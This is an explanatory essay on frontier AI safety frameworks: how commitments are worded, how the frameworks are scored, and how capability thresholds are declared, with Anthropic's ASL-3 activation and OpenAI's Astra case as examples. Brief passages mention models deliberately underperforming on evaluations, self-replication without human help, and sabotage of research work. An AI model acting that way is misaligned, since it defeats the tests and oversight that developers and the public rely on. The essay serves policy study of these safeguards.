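# Testing whether frontier AI safety commitments change company decisions

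## What frontier safety commitments are and how they could affect a decision

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI company explains how it will assess and manage severe risks from its most capable models, which the industry calls frontier models. For example, a model might help an amateur make a biological weapon, carry out major cyberattacks, or automate AI research faster than its developers can follow. A framework contains commitments, which are public statements that the company will or will not do something under stated conditions. Most of these began as voluntary promises, and the companies that wrote them also interpret them and can revise them. Outsiders can read the frameworks and see which models a company releases, but they rarely see how it decided to train, delay or release a model, and they disagree about how much the frameworks influenced those decisions.

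### From the White House to Seoul

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists the first prominent set of promises, eight commitments that several leading companies made in July of that year. Among other things, the companies agreed to red-team their models (have people attack them in search of dangerous behaviour), share information about risks, report each new model's capabilities and limits, and protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could use to run it. The list has no level of danger at which a company must change course, and no rule about stopping. A company could therefore find something alarming in a test, publish the finding, release the model anyway, and fairly claim to have kept all eight commitments.

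Two months later Anthropic (2023) published version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which did have thresholds. The idea came largely from METR, a nonprofit, then called ARC Evals, that tests models for dangerous capabilities. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), published a week after Anthropic's policy, defines an RSP as specifying the level of capability that a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and the conditions under which it would be too dangerous to keep deploying or scaling up models until those protections improve. METR credited the researcher Paul Christiano with much of the intellectual content. OpenAI adopted its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

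Holden Karnofsky, who had helped develop the idea, later called the common core of these policies an "if-then commitment" in a primer, the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Under such a commitment, if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the company will delay deployment or development if it needs time to put them there. The early frameworks fitted this form to different degrees. OpenAI graded models from low to critical in four categories of risk. Based on their scores after safeguards, it would deploy only models rated medium or below and continue developing only those rated high or below. Google DeepMind described its thresholds and a range of safeguards, but it would decide case by case which safeguards to apply at each threshold.

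In May 2024 this kind of commitment spread to companies that had no framework. At a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies, including firms from China and the United Arab Emirates, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to the copy of the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025, and to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. They also promised, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Each company would choose its own thresholds, with input from governments and other "trusted actors".

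Twelve companies had published frontier AI safety policies by the end of 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve policies cover deployment safeguards, some kind of accountability, and a process for updates. Nine contain capability thresholds, nine contain conditions for halting a deployment, and eight contain conditions for halting development. The three policies without capability thresholds therefore lack the "if" part of an if-then commitment.

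### The parts of a framework

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy is still a good example because it spells out each part. Suppose Anthropic is training a model that might help someone make a biological weapon.

Anthropic set thresholds by sorting models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the levels laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. A model reaches the third level, ASL-3, if access to it would substantially increase the risk of deliberate catastrophic harm compared with search engines and textbooks. Anthropic used "catastrophic" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

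An evaluation tests whether a model is near the threshold. Anthropic committed to testing every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is roughly the computing power used in training, adjusted for better techniques. It aimed to have the tests trigger at about a sixth of the effective compute at which the danger would begin. A model that narrowly misses triggering one test could then grow fourfold before the next and still be below the dangerous level. This works only if the tests measure the right thing, and Anthropic acknowledged that experts disagreed about the threats and that the tests were hard to design.

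Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic would need security good enough that criminals and terrorists were unlikely to steal the weights, and that a state could do so only at significant expense. It could deploy the model only if world-class experts spent dozens of hours on each topic trying to extract dangerous help and failed.

The board of directors approves changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside panel with no financial stake in the company. A Responsible Scaling Officer oversees the policy's execution and reports quarterly to the board and the Trust. The procedure for responding to a triggered test does not specify who declares that a model has crossed the threshold.

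If the test triggers and the safeguards are missing, Anthropic pauses training and studies the model. If the staff conclude that the test was too cautious, they write a new one, update the policy and resume training. If the model is close to the threshold, training stays on hold until the safeguards exist. If the model is already past it, the company locks down the weights, and senior executives consider whether to delete them. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

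Other companies' frameworks have the same structure, and real cases have since tested some of them. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards for models at its "Critical" level even during development. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cybersecurity capabilities in its upcoming model Astra.

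### What the authors of the idea wanted

Karnofsky, who went on to join Anthropic, has since described three goals that he had in mind in 2023.

The first was to create forcing functions, which are public goals that make an organisation do work it would otherwise put off. For example, a company might announce that a model with a certain capability is not safe without a certain safeguard. Falling short would be embarrassing, and employees in every department know that the leadership has publicly backed the goal, so the work gets people and money sooner than it otherwise would. Karnofsky stressed that this does not require an ironclad promise. Some testimony from the time suggests that a commitment had this effect at Anthropic. Its chief executive told governments in *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit* (Amodei, 2023) that teams such as security and red-teaming had "had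 to greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of being ready for ASL-3. He gave no figures, though, and he was recommending his own company's policy to an audience of regulators.

Karnofsky also wanted a testbed for regulation. Companies would try out evaluations and safeguards, and governments could later require the ones that worked. METR gave the same reason in 2023 and added that it expected voluntary commitments alone to be too weak to contain the risks. Amodei called the policies a prototype for regulation.

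The remaining goal was shared knowledge of the risks. People who expected dangerous models within a year or two could not agree with people who expected none for decades on whether to slow down, but both groups might agree on which test results would be alarming and what should follow. The results could then settle some of their disagreement.

Karnofsky wrote in February 2026 that a large voluntary pause in AI development was not a core goal. He was defending version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, a rewrite he had led that dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally, so there is reason for some caution about his memory of the original aims. But METR's advice from 2023 supports him on one point. METR advised developers to write in some flexibility, so that a cautious company could in some scenarios keep scaling if its rivals' progress posed unacceptable risks and it had exhausted other ways of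 preventing them. The company was to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its scaling was no longer safe. METR had planned for a company to continue in that situation, so it was not counting on one company to stop alone.

### The policies as promises to stop

Many readers nonetheless took the policies for promises to stop, with good reason. In version 1.0, Anthropic committed to pause scaling, or delay new models, whenever its ability to scale exceeded its ability to comply with its own safety procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement on the British government's proposals, called this commitment "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy. *RSPs are pauses done right* (Hubinger, 2023), by an Anthropic researcher who had been involved in the drafting, described a future in which laboratories commit to stop scaling at set capabilities and resume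 only when they meet set safety targets. The opening summary of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) presents the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

The Seoul text had a similar reception. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the companies' commitments "to halt their models where they present extreme risks". Karnofsky concedes that people could easily get the impression of a binding promise, and that Anthropic is responsible for that impression.

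The two readings call for different evidence. If a framework is a promise to stop, the relevant evidence is an interrupted training run or a postponed release, and a framework that has never delayed anything appears to have had no effect. If it is a forcing function, the relevant evidence is hiring, budgets and safeguards that came earlier than they otherwise would have, and a framework could be fully effective without delaying any model.

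The readings overlap, because a forcing function may depend on the threat of a stop. Amodei advised other companies to make their staff expect that a missed RSP deadline would directly affect the company's ability to train models and ship products. Karnofsky thinks most of the pressure was milder and arose because everyone at the company knew that the leadership had publicly backed the goal, and anyone who endangered it met friction. If Amodei's account is closer to the truth, a company that drops the threat of stopping also loses some of the pressure.

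### Four questions about any commitment

Arguments about whether safety commitments "work" tend to run together four questions that need different evidence.

1. Does the text rule anything out? It does if there is something the company might want to do that would plainly breach it. Google DeepMind's first framework covered the case of a model that reached a warning threshold before its safeguards were ready. The company would then "put on hold further deployment or development, or implement additional protocols". After that "or", a company that kept training could point to its protocols.

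2. Was it kept? This is compliance: conduct that matches the text, whatever the reason for the conduct. Outside groups now score companies on it, and some laws require it.

3. Was it changed when it became inconvenient? A company that rewrites a rule the day before it would have broken it has a perfect record of compliance. The Seoul signatories reserved the right to let their approaches evolve, provided that they explained the changes in public.

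4. Did it alter what the company did? This is counterfactual influence, the difference between what a company did and what it would have done without the commitment. It is the hardest of the four to establish, since nobody observes the second half of the comparison.

A company can keep a commitment without the commitment changing any of its decisions. For example, the last of the eight White House commitments is to develop and deploy frontier AI systems to help address society's greatest challenges, such as climate change and the early detection of cancer. A company that sells AI models to hospitals and laboratories keeps this promise through its ordinary business, and would have sought those customers anyway.

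Conversely, a promise can change a company's conduct even if the company breaks it. For example, a firm might pledge to have a filter for dangerous biology questions by June and not deliver it until October, but without the pledge it would never have built one. The Seoul deadline may be a real example on a larger scale. Six of the sixteen original signatories (IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai) are absent from the list of published policies that METR compiled in December 2025, ten months after the deadline. Unless they published something that METR did not count, they broke their promise. But seven other signatories that had no framework when they signed, including Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, are on the list. Some of the seven might have written one without the pledge, because the European Union and California were by then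 drawing up rules that called for similar documents, but the list doesn't show how many.

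## How specific a commitment must be to rule anything out

The content of a commitment is the set of actions it forbids or requires in each situation the company might face. Suppose a company's new model scores alarmingly well on a test of biological weapons knowledge. The company could release the model, release it with filters, keep it for internal use, shelve it, or start training a bigger one. A commitment has content if it rules out at least one of these options. It is vacuous if, in every situation likely to arise, the company could take any action it might want to take without breaching it.

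To rule anything out, a commitment must forbid something the company might want to do. A promise never to sell model weights to terrorists fails this test because no company was going to do that. However, a commitment can pass the test without forbidding anything dangerous.

### Five clauses, from firm to discretionary

Clauses with dates and numbers most clearly rule something out. In version 3.4 of its RSP, from July 2026, Anthropic promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months and to share the unredacted text with at least 200 employees. If seven months pass without a report, outsiders can see that Anthropic has broken its policy. The same version commits Anthropic to keeping filters against help with chemical and biological weapons that are at least as robust as the first ones it built for ASL-3. Anthropic would breach this commitment if it dropped the filters to save computing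 costs, but it could replace them with different ones that were at least as robust. An outsider would need test results to know whether the new ones were weaker.

If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Training the model further with no standard in place would be a plain breach. But OpenAI writes the standard, so it also controls when the halt can end. Writing the standard is not quite enough, because the framework separately requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development. It is also unclear whether "further development" covers only that model or its successors too.

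For models at the lower High threshold, OpenAI will not deploy until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. The wording is just as firm, but it leaves open what counts as sufficient. An internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, judges whether the safeguards suffice, and OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject its recommendation. Releasing a High model with no safeguards would breach the clause, but it is hard to describe a release with some safeguards that would, because the company that wants to release the model also decides whether they are sufficient. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the new text, objects that the sections on safeguards mostly give no level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

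Changing a single verb can stop a commitment from ruling anything out. In version 2.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind promised that a safety case, its written argument that a model is safe enough, "will be updated through red-teaming and revisions to our threat models". The company would break that promise if it revised a threat model without updating the safety case. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares this with version 3.0, where the safety case "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring". Under that wording, Google DeepMind can choose whether to update the safety case, whatever the monitoring finds.

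Anthropic's current policy has a similar clause about pausing. Where its commitments about competitors do not apply, Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have the final say on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on any plans that follow from it. They would keep the commitment even if they seriously considered a pause for only an afternoon and then released the model. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, a freedom it would have without any policy.

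Still, the policy does set specific procedures for this decision. Staff must draft the Risk Report and colleagues must criticise it before the two executives decide, and the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust then receive both the report and the criticism. So apart from the benchmark for filters and some promises to delay that depend on competitors, version 3.4 mostly requires the company to explain the release of a dangerous model but does not prohibit it.

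### Twelve frameworks scored

Clauses picked by hand may be unrepresentative. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, assessed all twelve published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. They derived the criteria from risk management standards in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria cover four equally weighted dimensions: identifying risks, analysing them (including how much risk the company will accept), treating them with safeguards, and governance, which covers who decides and who checks.

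Each criterion has a checklist. A company scores 0% if its framework omits the criterion, 10% if it only acknowledges it, 25% for partial treatment, 50% for moderate treatment, and 75%, 90% or 100% for increasingly thorough treatment. A company scores lower for writing "we may consider" than for writing "we will". One researcher scored the first three dimensions and another scored governance. Two others then reviewed all 780 scores for consistency. The team published the quotations and reasoning behind every score.

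| Company | Governance | Treatment | Analysis | Identification | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% | 18% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% | 16% |
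| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% | 18% |
| Best provision on every criterion | 75% | 54% | 39% | 47% | 54% |

The bottom row describes an imaginary company that copied the best of the twelve companies' provisions on each criterion. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates that ranked third. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its framework, which it replaced in February 2026.

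Stelling and colleagues found discretionary wording where it matters most, including in policies on pausing development. No company scored above 50% for a policy of halting development when safeguards fall short, and eight scored 25% or less. The four at 50% include OpenAI, with its "halt further development" clause, and xAI, which wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are "material and unjustifiable". By the vacuity test, only OpenAI's clause forbids anything, yet both companies get the same mark. Companies get credit under the rubric for addressing a subject in some detail, so even a high score doesn't show that a company has bound itself.

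The companies did better at describing how they decide whether to go ahead or stop, with ten of the twelve scoring at least 50%. Under these descriptions, the company's executives typically make the final decision. OpenAI's leadership, for example, is responsible for all final decisions, "including accepting residual risks", meaning those that remain after safeguards. So the companies are fairly precise about who will decide, but much less precise about what decision a given set of evidence would require.

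Companies also tend to promise to develop safeguards without specifying them in advance. In version 2.2, Anthropic described its existing ASL-2 safeguards in detail but described ASL-3 mainly by the outcomes the safeguards should achieve, and set no security standard for ASL-4. Google DeepMind listed measures that its response to a dangerous model "may include". No company scored above 10% for setting a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden help).

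Deferring the details weakens a promise in a different way from writing "may". A company that promises "adequate safeguards, to be specified later" has committed to doing something, but it will choose the safeguards when the model is finished and the pressure to release it is greatest.

The overall scores therefore roughly reflect how much each company has written down, but they are a poor guide to how much it has ruled out. Amazon has the best score for security measures, 74%, because it describes them over nearly three pages and names its encryption standards. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company could also score well with thresholds set so high that no model would reach them in time. The scores also don't measure conduct. Meta scores a point higher than Google DeepMind here because its commitments are more explicit, but AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that also considers what companies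 do, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

### Whether aviation is a fair standard

The scores are so low partly because of the standard chosen. Airlines and nuclear operators developed their practices over decades, largely by learning from accidents, while AI companies have been writing frameworks since 2023. Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark aspirational, but argue that regulators and investors may expect similar assurance from AI companies, and that developers cannot count on learning from accidents if some accidents would be irreversible.

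This defence is convincing for governance. An internal audit department or a board risk committee requires no new science, and banks have long had both. The best existing provisions add up to 75% on governance, while the median company scores 20%. Seven of the twelve companies score zero for internal audit, and it seems fair to mark them down for that.

A low score for risk analysis could reflect the state of the science as much as reluctance to commit. To get full marks, a company would have to state the probability and severity of harm it is willing to accept, and there may not yet be reliable methods for estimating the probability that a given model contributes to, say, an epidemic. Even the best provisions of all twelve companies, taken together, score only 39%.

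Comparing companies with one another avoids the problem. The median company scores 18%, about a third of the 54% that a company would get by matching the top score on every criterion. But on 16 of the 65 criteria, the top score belongs to a company outside the five leading developers, and a company with weaker models can promise more because it is less likely to have to deliver soon. The 54% therefore probably overstates what a leading developer would find practical to sign.

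### A prediction test

Stelling and colleagues conclude that vague commitments make it difficult to predict what companies will do. They inferred this from the wording, but a researcher could test it directly by giving a dozen independent readers a framework and a set of evaluation results, but not telling them what the company did. Without conferring, the readers would judge whether the framework forbids, requires or leaves open each of several actions, such as further training, internal use and public release. If they agree, the text has a definite meaning in that case. If half of them think it forbids a release and half think it doesn't, the company can pick whichever reading it prefers.

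Readers would agree perfectly about a framework that permits everything, so agreement alone is not enough. Some of the evaluation results should be bad enough that any meaningful policy would forbid something. The researcher should also correct for chance agreement. If two readers each answer "permitted" 90% of the time and "forbidden" 10% of the time, regardless of the evidence, they will agree by chance in 82% of cases (0.9² + 0.1²), so an observed agreement of 85% is barely better than chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard correction, divides the observed agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Here it is (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.17, where 1 is perfect agreement.

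Reviewers in the scoring study graded how well each document covered a topic and revisited the scores until little disagreement remained. This is a sensible way to produce a rating, but it is not a prediction test, which would measure the disagreement that this process removes.

OpenAI's model Astra would make a good test case, because in August 2026 the company could not rule out that the model had Critical cybersecurity capabilities. One reader of the framework could hold that the duty to halt begins only when OpenAI concludes that a model *has* reached the threshold, so the framework did not yet forbid anything. Another could cite a passage requiring additional safeguards during development for models "forecasted to reach Critical capability", and conclude that training could continue with those safeguards. A stricter reader could argue that development had to stop, because a model OpenAI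 could not clear should count as Critical and the framework contained no Critical standard.

OpenAI's actions fall somewhere between these readings. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks, partly because of a separate security incident involving the company Hugging Face. It also kept its largest planned run on hold. Meanwhile, some work on Astra continued under new security rules, and much of the rest stayed paused. In *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra as its first Critical model.

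Whether OpenAI complied in August depends on which reader is right, and the framework does not settle that. It is easier to judge OpenAI's related statement that it would "expect to further update" the framework before any model reached the Critical level. OpenAI had not made that update by 18 August, but failing to make it would not be a breach, because OpenAI said only that it expected to.

### The case for flexible wording

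Karnofsky thinks critics put too much weight on specificity. He argues that a rigid rule can bind a company to the wrong action when the facts turn out differently than expected, and that a policy that looks vague from outside can have large effects inside the company. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical commentary on the 2026 rewrite, thezvi says Karnofsky believes the earlier strategy of specific commitments was a mistake and aspirational goals are better.

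Anthropic's experience with its first policy offers some support for this. The policy required tests every three months, and Anthropic later reported that it had once finished a round three days late. The rule was specific enough for the company to identify even a trivial breach. But Anthropic also found that the schedule led its teams to spend time on frequent testing that they could have spent improving the tests, and in October 2024 it extended the interval to six months.

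In a more serious example, Anthropic's first policy automatically required stricter safeguards (ASL-3) for any model that could copy itself and survive without human help. By October 2024 the company believed that this ability, at the level it had originally described, did not call for those safeguards, and it turned the trigger into a checkpoint that prompts further testing. If a model had reached the old trigger before the change, Anthropic would have had to spend money and staff time on protections it no longer thought necessary. For similar reasons, it has stopped listing the exact controls that future models will need, an approach it found "overly rigid", and instead asks for a strong argument that the risk is low.

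The argument about vague-looking policies rests on the forcing functions that Karnofsky had in mind from the start. Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals that it says are not hard commitments. Missing a goal breaches nothing, so the goals are nearly empty as promises, but Anthropic has to report publicly on whether it met them. In April 2026, less than six weeks after the new policy took effect, it announced that it had met two goals: launching a set of ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. Both involved real work, though the speed suggests that some of it was already under way.

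The main objection to flexibility is that it leaves room for motivated reasoning. The people who interpret an open-ended clause usually also want to release the model. Even in good faith, an executive whose main competitor released a model last week will find a reassuring reading of an ambiguous test easier to believe. Anthropic's own examples are open to this suspicion, because in each case the company that judged the strict rule mistaken stood to benefit from not following it.

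Anthropic concedes part of the point in version 3.4, writing that one developer's idea of good risk assessment may be very different from another's and that third parties should ideally judge whether the arguments are adequate. According to the review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, Google DeepMind's latest framework, from April 2026, has the same weakness because it still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

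Discretion can also make a company more careful. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out involved assessments "more subjective than we would like". The policy required nothing further for a model below the threshold, but Anthropic still published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, because it had promised one when it released the previous model. A sceptic would attribute the report to that separate, quite specific promise rather than to discretion.

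Neither the defenders of flexible wording nor the defenders of firm wording have yet produced the evidence they need. Defenders of flexible wording need cases in which a company used its discretion to act against its own interests when the text did not require it to, with records from before the decision showing that the policy was a reason. They also need examples of strict rules that would have done harm, as judged by someone with nothing to gain from relaxing them. Defenders of firm wording need cases in which the evidence pointed to danger, flexible wording let the company proceed, and a stricter clause would have stopped it.

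That last condition is hard to meet, because a company can amend an inconvenient clause. Precise wording at least makes the amendment visible. Anyone can see a company change "three months" to "six months", but if its executives quietly lower their standard for "sufficient", the text stays the same.

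## Thresholds as triggers and who decides they are crossed

A threshold has no effect until someone at the company declares that a model has crossed it. Staff must first choose a test and decide what its results mean. Either decision could let the company reach the answer it prefers without changing its written policy.

### From a capability to a decision

Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, a model crossed the threshold for biological and similar weapons if it could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use such weapons.

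Nobody can directly test whether Claude would help someone acquire a biological weapon, so Anthropic uses substitute tests. It described one trial in the system card for Claude Opus 4, the report released with the model. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The trial already relies on someone's judgement that writing a plan could represent carrying it out.

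To interpret the scores, Anthropic divided the average score with Claude by the average score without it, and called the result "uplift". It judged that uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that uplift of 5 or more would create significant additional risk. Both thresholds came from its own analysis of the threat, and it admitted that it was not sure how uplift in a trial translates to the real world.

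The next step is to declare that the threshold has been crossed. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's RSP, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. Some duties also depend on the company's own conclusions. For example, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of *determining* that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than earlier models did, so a slow investigation postpones the duty without breaching it. Consequences such as stronger safeguards, a published report or a pause follow only after the declaration.

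The two bars in the trial reflect two kinds of test. A rule-out test can show that a model is below a threshold, and a rule-in test can show that it is above. A model with an uplift of 4, for example, would fail the first without passing the second. Most of Anthropic's tests are rule-out tests, because rule-in tests are harder to run and usually need human participants. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists seven developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and credits only Anthropic with reporting a human uplift trial.

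When neither kind of test succeeds, the framework's default therefore determines whether the model needs safeguards. A framework that requires safeguards only once the company has shown that a model is dangerous would allow an unprotected release in this case, while one that requires them unless the company has shown that the model is safe would not. Anthropic's policy took the second approach from October 2024, when it began to require an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far below each threshold.

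Even a good rule-out result is weaker evidence than it looks because, as Collman, Rogero and Brewer point out in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, a test gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. Later users may get more out of the model than the testers did, and a capable model might deliberately underperform on the test.

### The activation of ASL-3

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 safeguards, the first time it had used them. It had largely decided this before it saw the test results. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below the threshold to need only the baseline safeguards (ASL-2), but it had improved on some tasks related to biological weapons. After launching Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic decided to use the ASL-3 safeguards for its next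 most advanced model even if it had not established that the model needed them. It wanted the safeguards to be ready before they became mandatory and expected to need practice with them.

The results for Opus 4 were mixed:

| Test | Bar | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning trial (uplift) | Acceptable at 2.8 or less, significant risk at 5 or more | 2.53 |
| Long virology task 1 | Ruled out below 0.5, ruled in above 0.8 | 0.83 |
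| Long virology task 2 | Same | 0.72 |
| Weapons knowledge questions | Matches or beats experts on more than 80% (27 of 33) | 17 of 33 |
| Designing DNA that evades screening | A viable design that evades several screening methods | None |

In the planning trial, participants with Opus 4 scored 63% on average and those without it scored 25%. The uplift of 2.53 was below the lower threshold, and every participant's plan contained critical failures, but Anthropic considered the result too close to rule out the danger. This was sensible because the groups were so small. The reported margin on the control group's average was 13 points either way, and an average of 22% instead of 25% would have raised the uplift to 2.86, above the lower threshold.

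The experts' impressions also supported caution. Deloitte's biosecurity staff questioned the model over three days and found that it substantially increased risk in some parts of acquiring a weapon, although it still made errors that would have stopped many attackers. Some outside testers told Anthropic that Opus 4 performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tried.

The decision on Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released on the same day as Opus 4, depended heavily on interpretation because no formula combined its test results. The model scored 0.55 and 0.635 on the two virology tasks, which put it in the middle zone that called for further evaluation. But its uplift was only 1.70 and Deloitte found it similar to Sonnet 3.7, so Anthropic cleared it for the baseline safeguards. Ho and Berg of the research group Epoch AI responded to the activation by asking exactly how Anthropic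 had reached its conclusion about Opus 4.

Perrigo reports in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said the company had not established that the model was dangerous, only that it was too close to the threshold to dismiss the possibility. Anthropic reserved the right to return to ASL-2 if further tests were reassuring.

It is hard to tell whether the policy forced this decision. Anthropic explains in its announcement that the higher standard is mandatory if a model reaches a threshold, or if the company has not yet determined that the model is sufficiently far below it. Opus 4 seems to fit the second condition, which would make ASL-3 mandatory. Yet Anthropic also presents the activation as a proactive choice, made under a provision that lets it apply more protection than it is sure it needs. Because Anthropic had settled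 on the safeguards in advance, the test results probably played a smaller part in triggering them than the word "threshold" suggests.

### The grey zone

More than nine months later, Anthropic still did not know whether the safeguards had been necessary. Karnofsky wrote in February 2026 that in May 2025 the company could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low, but that it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. It had made a significant effort to find out, including a well-resourced randomised trial whose results it had not yet published. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from the same month, gives three reasons for the continuing uncertainty. The company does not know how skilled the likely attackers are. Experts disagree about how much depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill of turning theory into laboratory work. And the company's tests use proxies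 for the dangerous tasks.

Karnofsky calls this situation the grey zone. It begins when a company can no longer make a good case that its model is safe, and ends when someone can make a case for danger that would convince most people. He thinks this zone may be vast. He now believes he was mistaken in 2023, when he helped design these policies and imagined something closer to a single line. He expected a company to cross that line early enough to avoid imposing serious risk but late enough for its warnings to persuade governments.

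If crossing a threshold requires a company to add filters, the company can act at the start of the grey zone, as Anthropic did, without losing much. A pause would set it back much more. Karnofsky expects that a company that paused at the start of the zone would look deluded and alarmist to outsiders, and that its competitors would benefit. But a company that waited until the end could spend years releasing models that were in fact dangerous.

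The width of the grey zone depends partly on politics. A drug regulator can refuse a medicine because the manufacturer has not shown that it is safe, without first proving harm. Under a similar rule for AI, a pause at the start of the grey zone would look ordinary. Karnofsky partly concedes this when he writes that he overestimated how willing policymakers would be to assume that AI is dangerous until someone proves it safe.

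A company also has less reason to determine whether a model has crossed a threshold once the safeguards are in place. After Opus 4, Anthropic applied ASL-3 to every model of similar or greater general ability and reserved its expensive uplift trials for weaker models that might qualify for less protection. Its February 2026 report therefore lists Opus 4's trial result in the column for Claude Opus 4.6, which was never put through the trial.

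Anthropic later became more definite about newer models. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judges, with "some uncertainty", that the model falls short of the next threshold, which concerns novel weapons.

### Declarations by OpenAI and Google DeepMind

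The two other leading developers made similar declarations about biological weapons in 2025. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) states that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all strengthened the safeguards on new models because they could not rule out through their own tests that the models might help someone create a biological weapon. All three acted without proof of danger, even though their frameworks define the thresholds differently.

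The companies assign the decision to different people. At OpenAI, the leadership has the final say. Google DeepMind has warning thresholds that models should reach before the dangerous level, which gives it a formal way to respond to doubt. Its February 2025 framework, as quoted by Collman and colleagues, then allowed a general release only after an "appropriate corporate governance body" found the safety case adequate. At both companies, the people who decide work for the developer. Collman and colleagues also object that Google DeepMind writes of models "reaching" a threshold instead of being assessed as reaching it. They argue that the shorter wording hides the possibility of a missed danger.

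OpenAI's declaration in 2026 that Astra's cybersecurity capabilities were Critical went further than the declarations of 2025, since OpenAI's framework attaches conditions to developing a Critical model as well as to releasing it. OpenAI was unsure for only weeks before it made the declaration, while Anthropic had been unsure for most of a year. The subject may explain some of the difference, because testers can watch a model break into a practice network but cannot ask volunteers to release a pathogen.

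### The automated research threshold

A precisely worded threshold can still be hard to apply. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is meant to mark the point where AI systems speed up their own improvement so much that every other danger could arrive very quickly. A model can cross it in two ways under version 3.4 of the RSP.

The first is that Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which means within a factor of five. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which requires Anthropic to see or expect capabilities improving at double the rate it would otherwise expect, and at double the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. Automated research must also plausibly be a substantial cause, so that the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

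Anthropic explains the doubling with an example. Suppose that in a normal year developers use 3 times as much computing power and their algorithms become 3 times as efficient. Together these give a 9-fold "effective scaleup", as if they had used 9 times the computing power with no change in algorithms. At double the rate of progress, developers make two normal years of gains in one year, so the effective scaleup is 9 × 9 = 81-fold.

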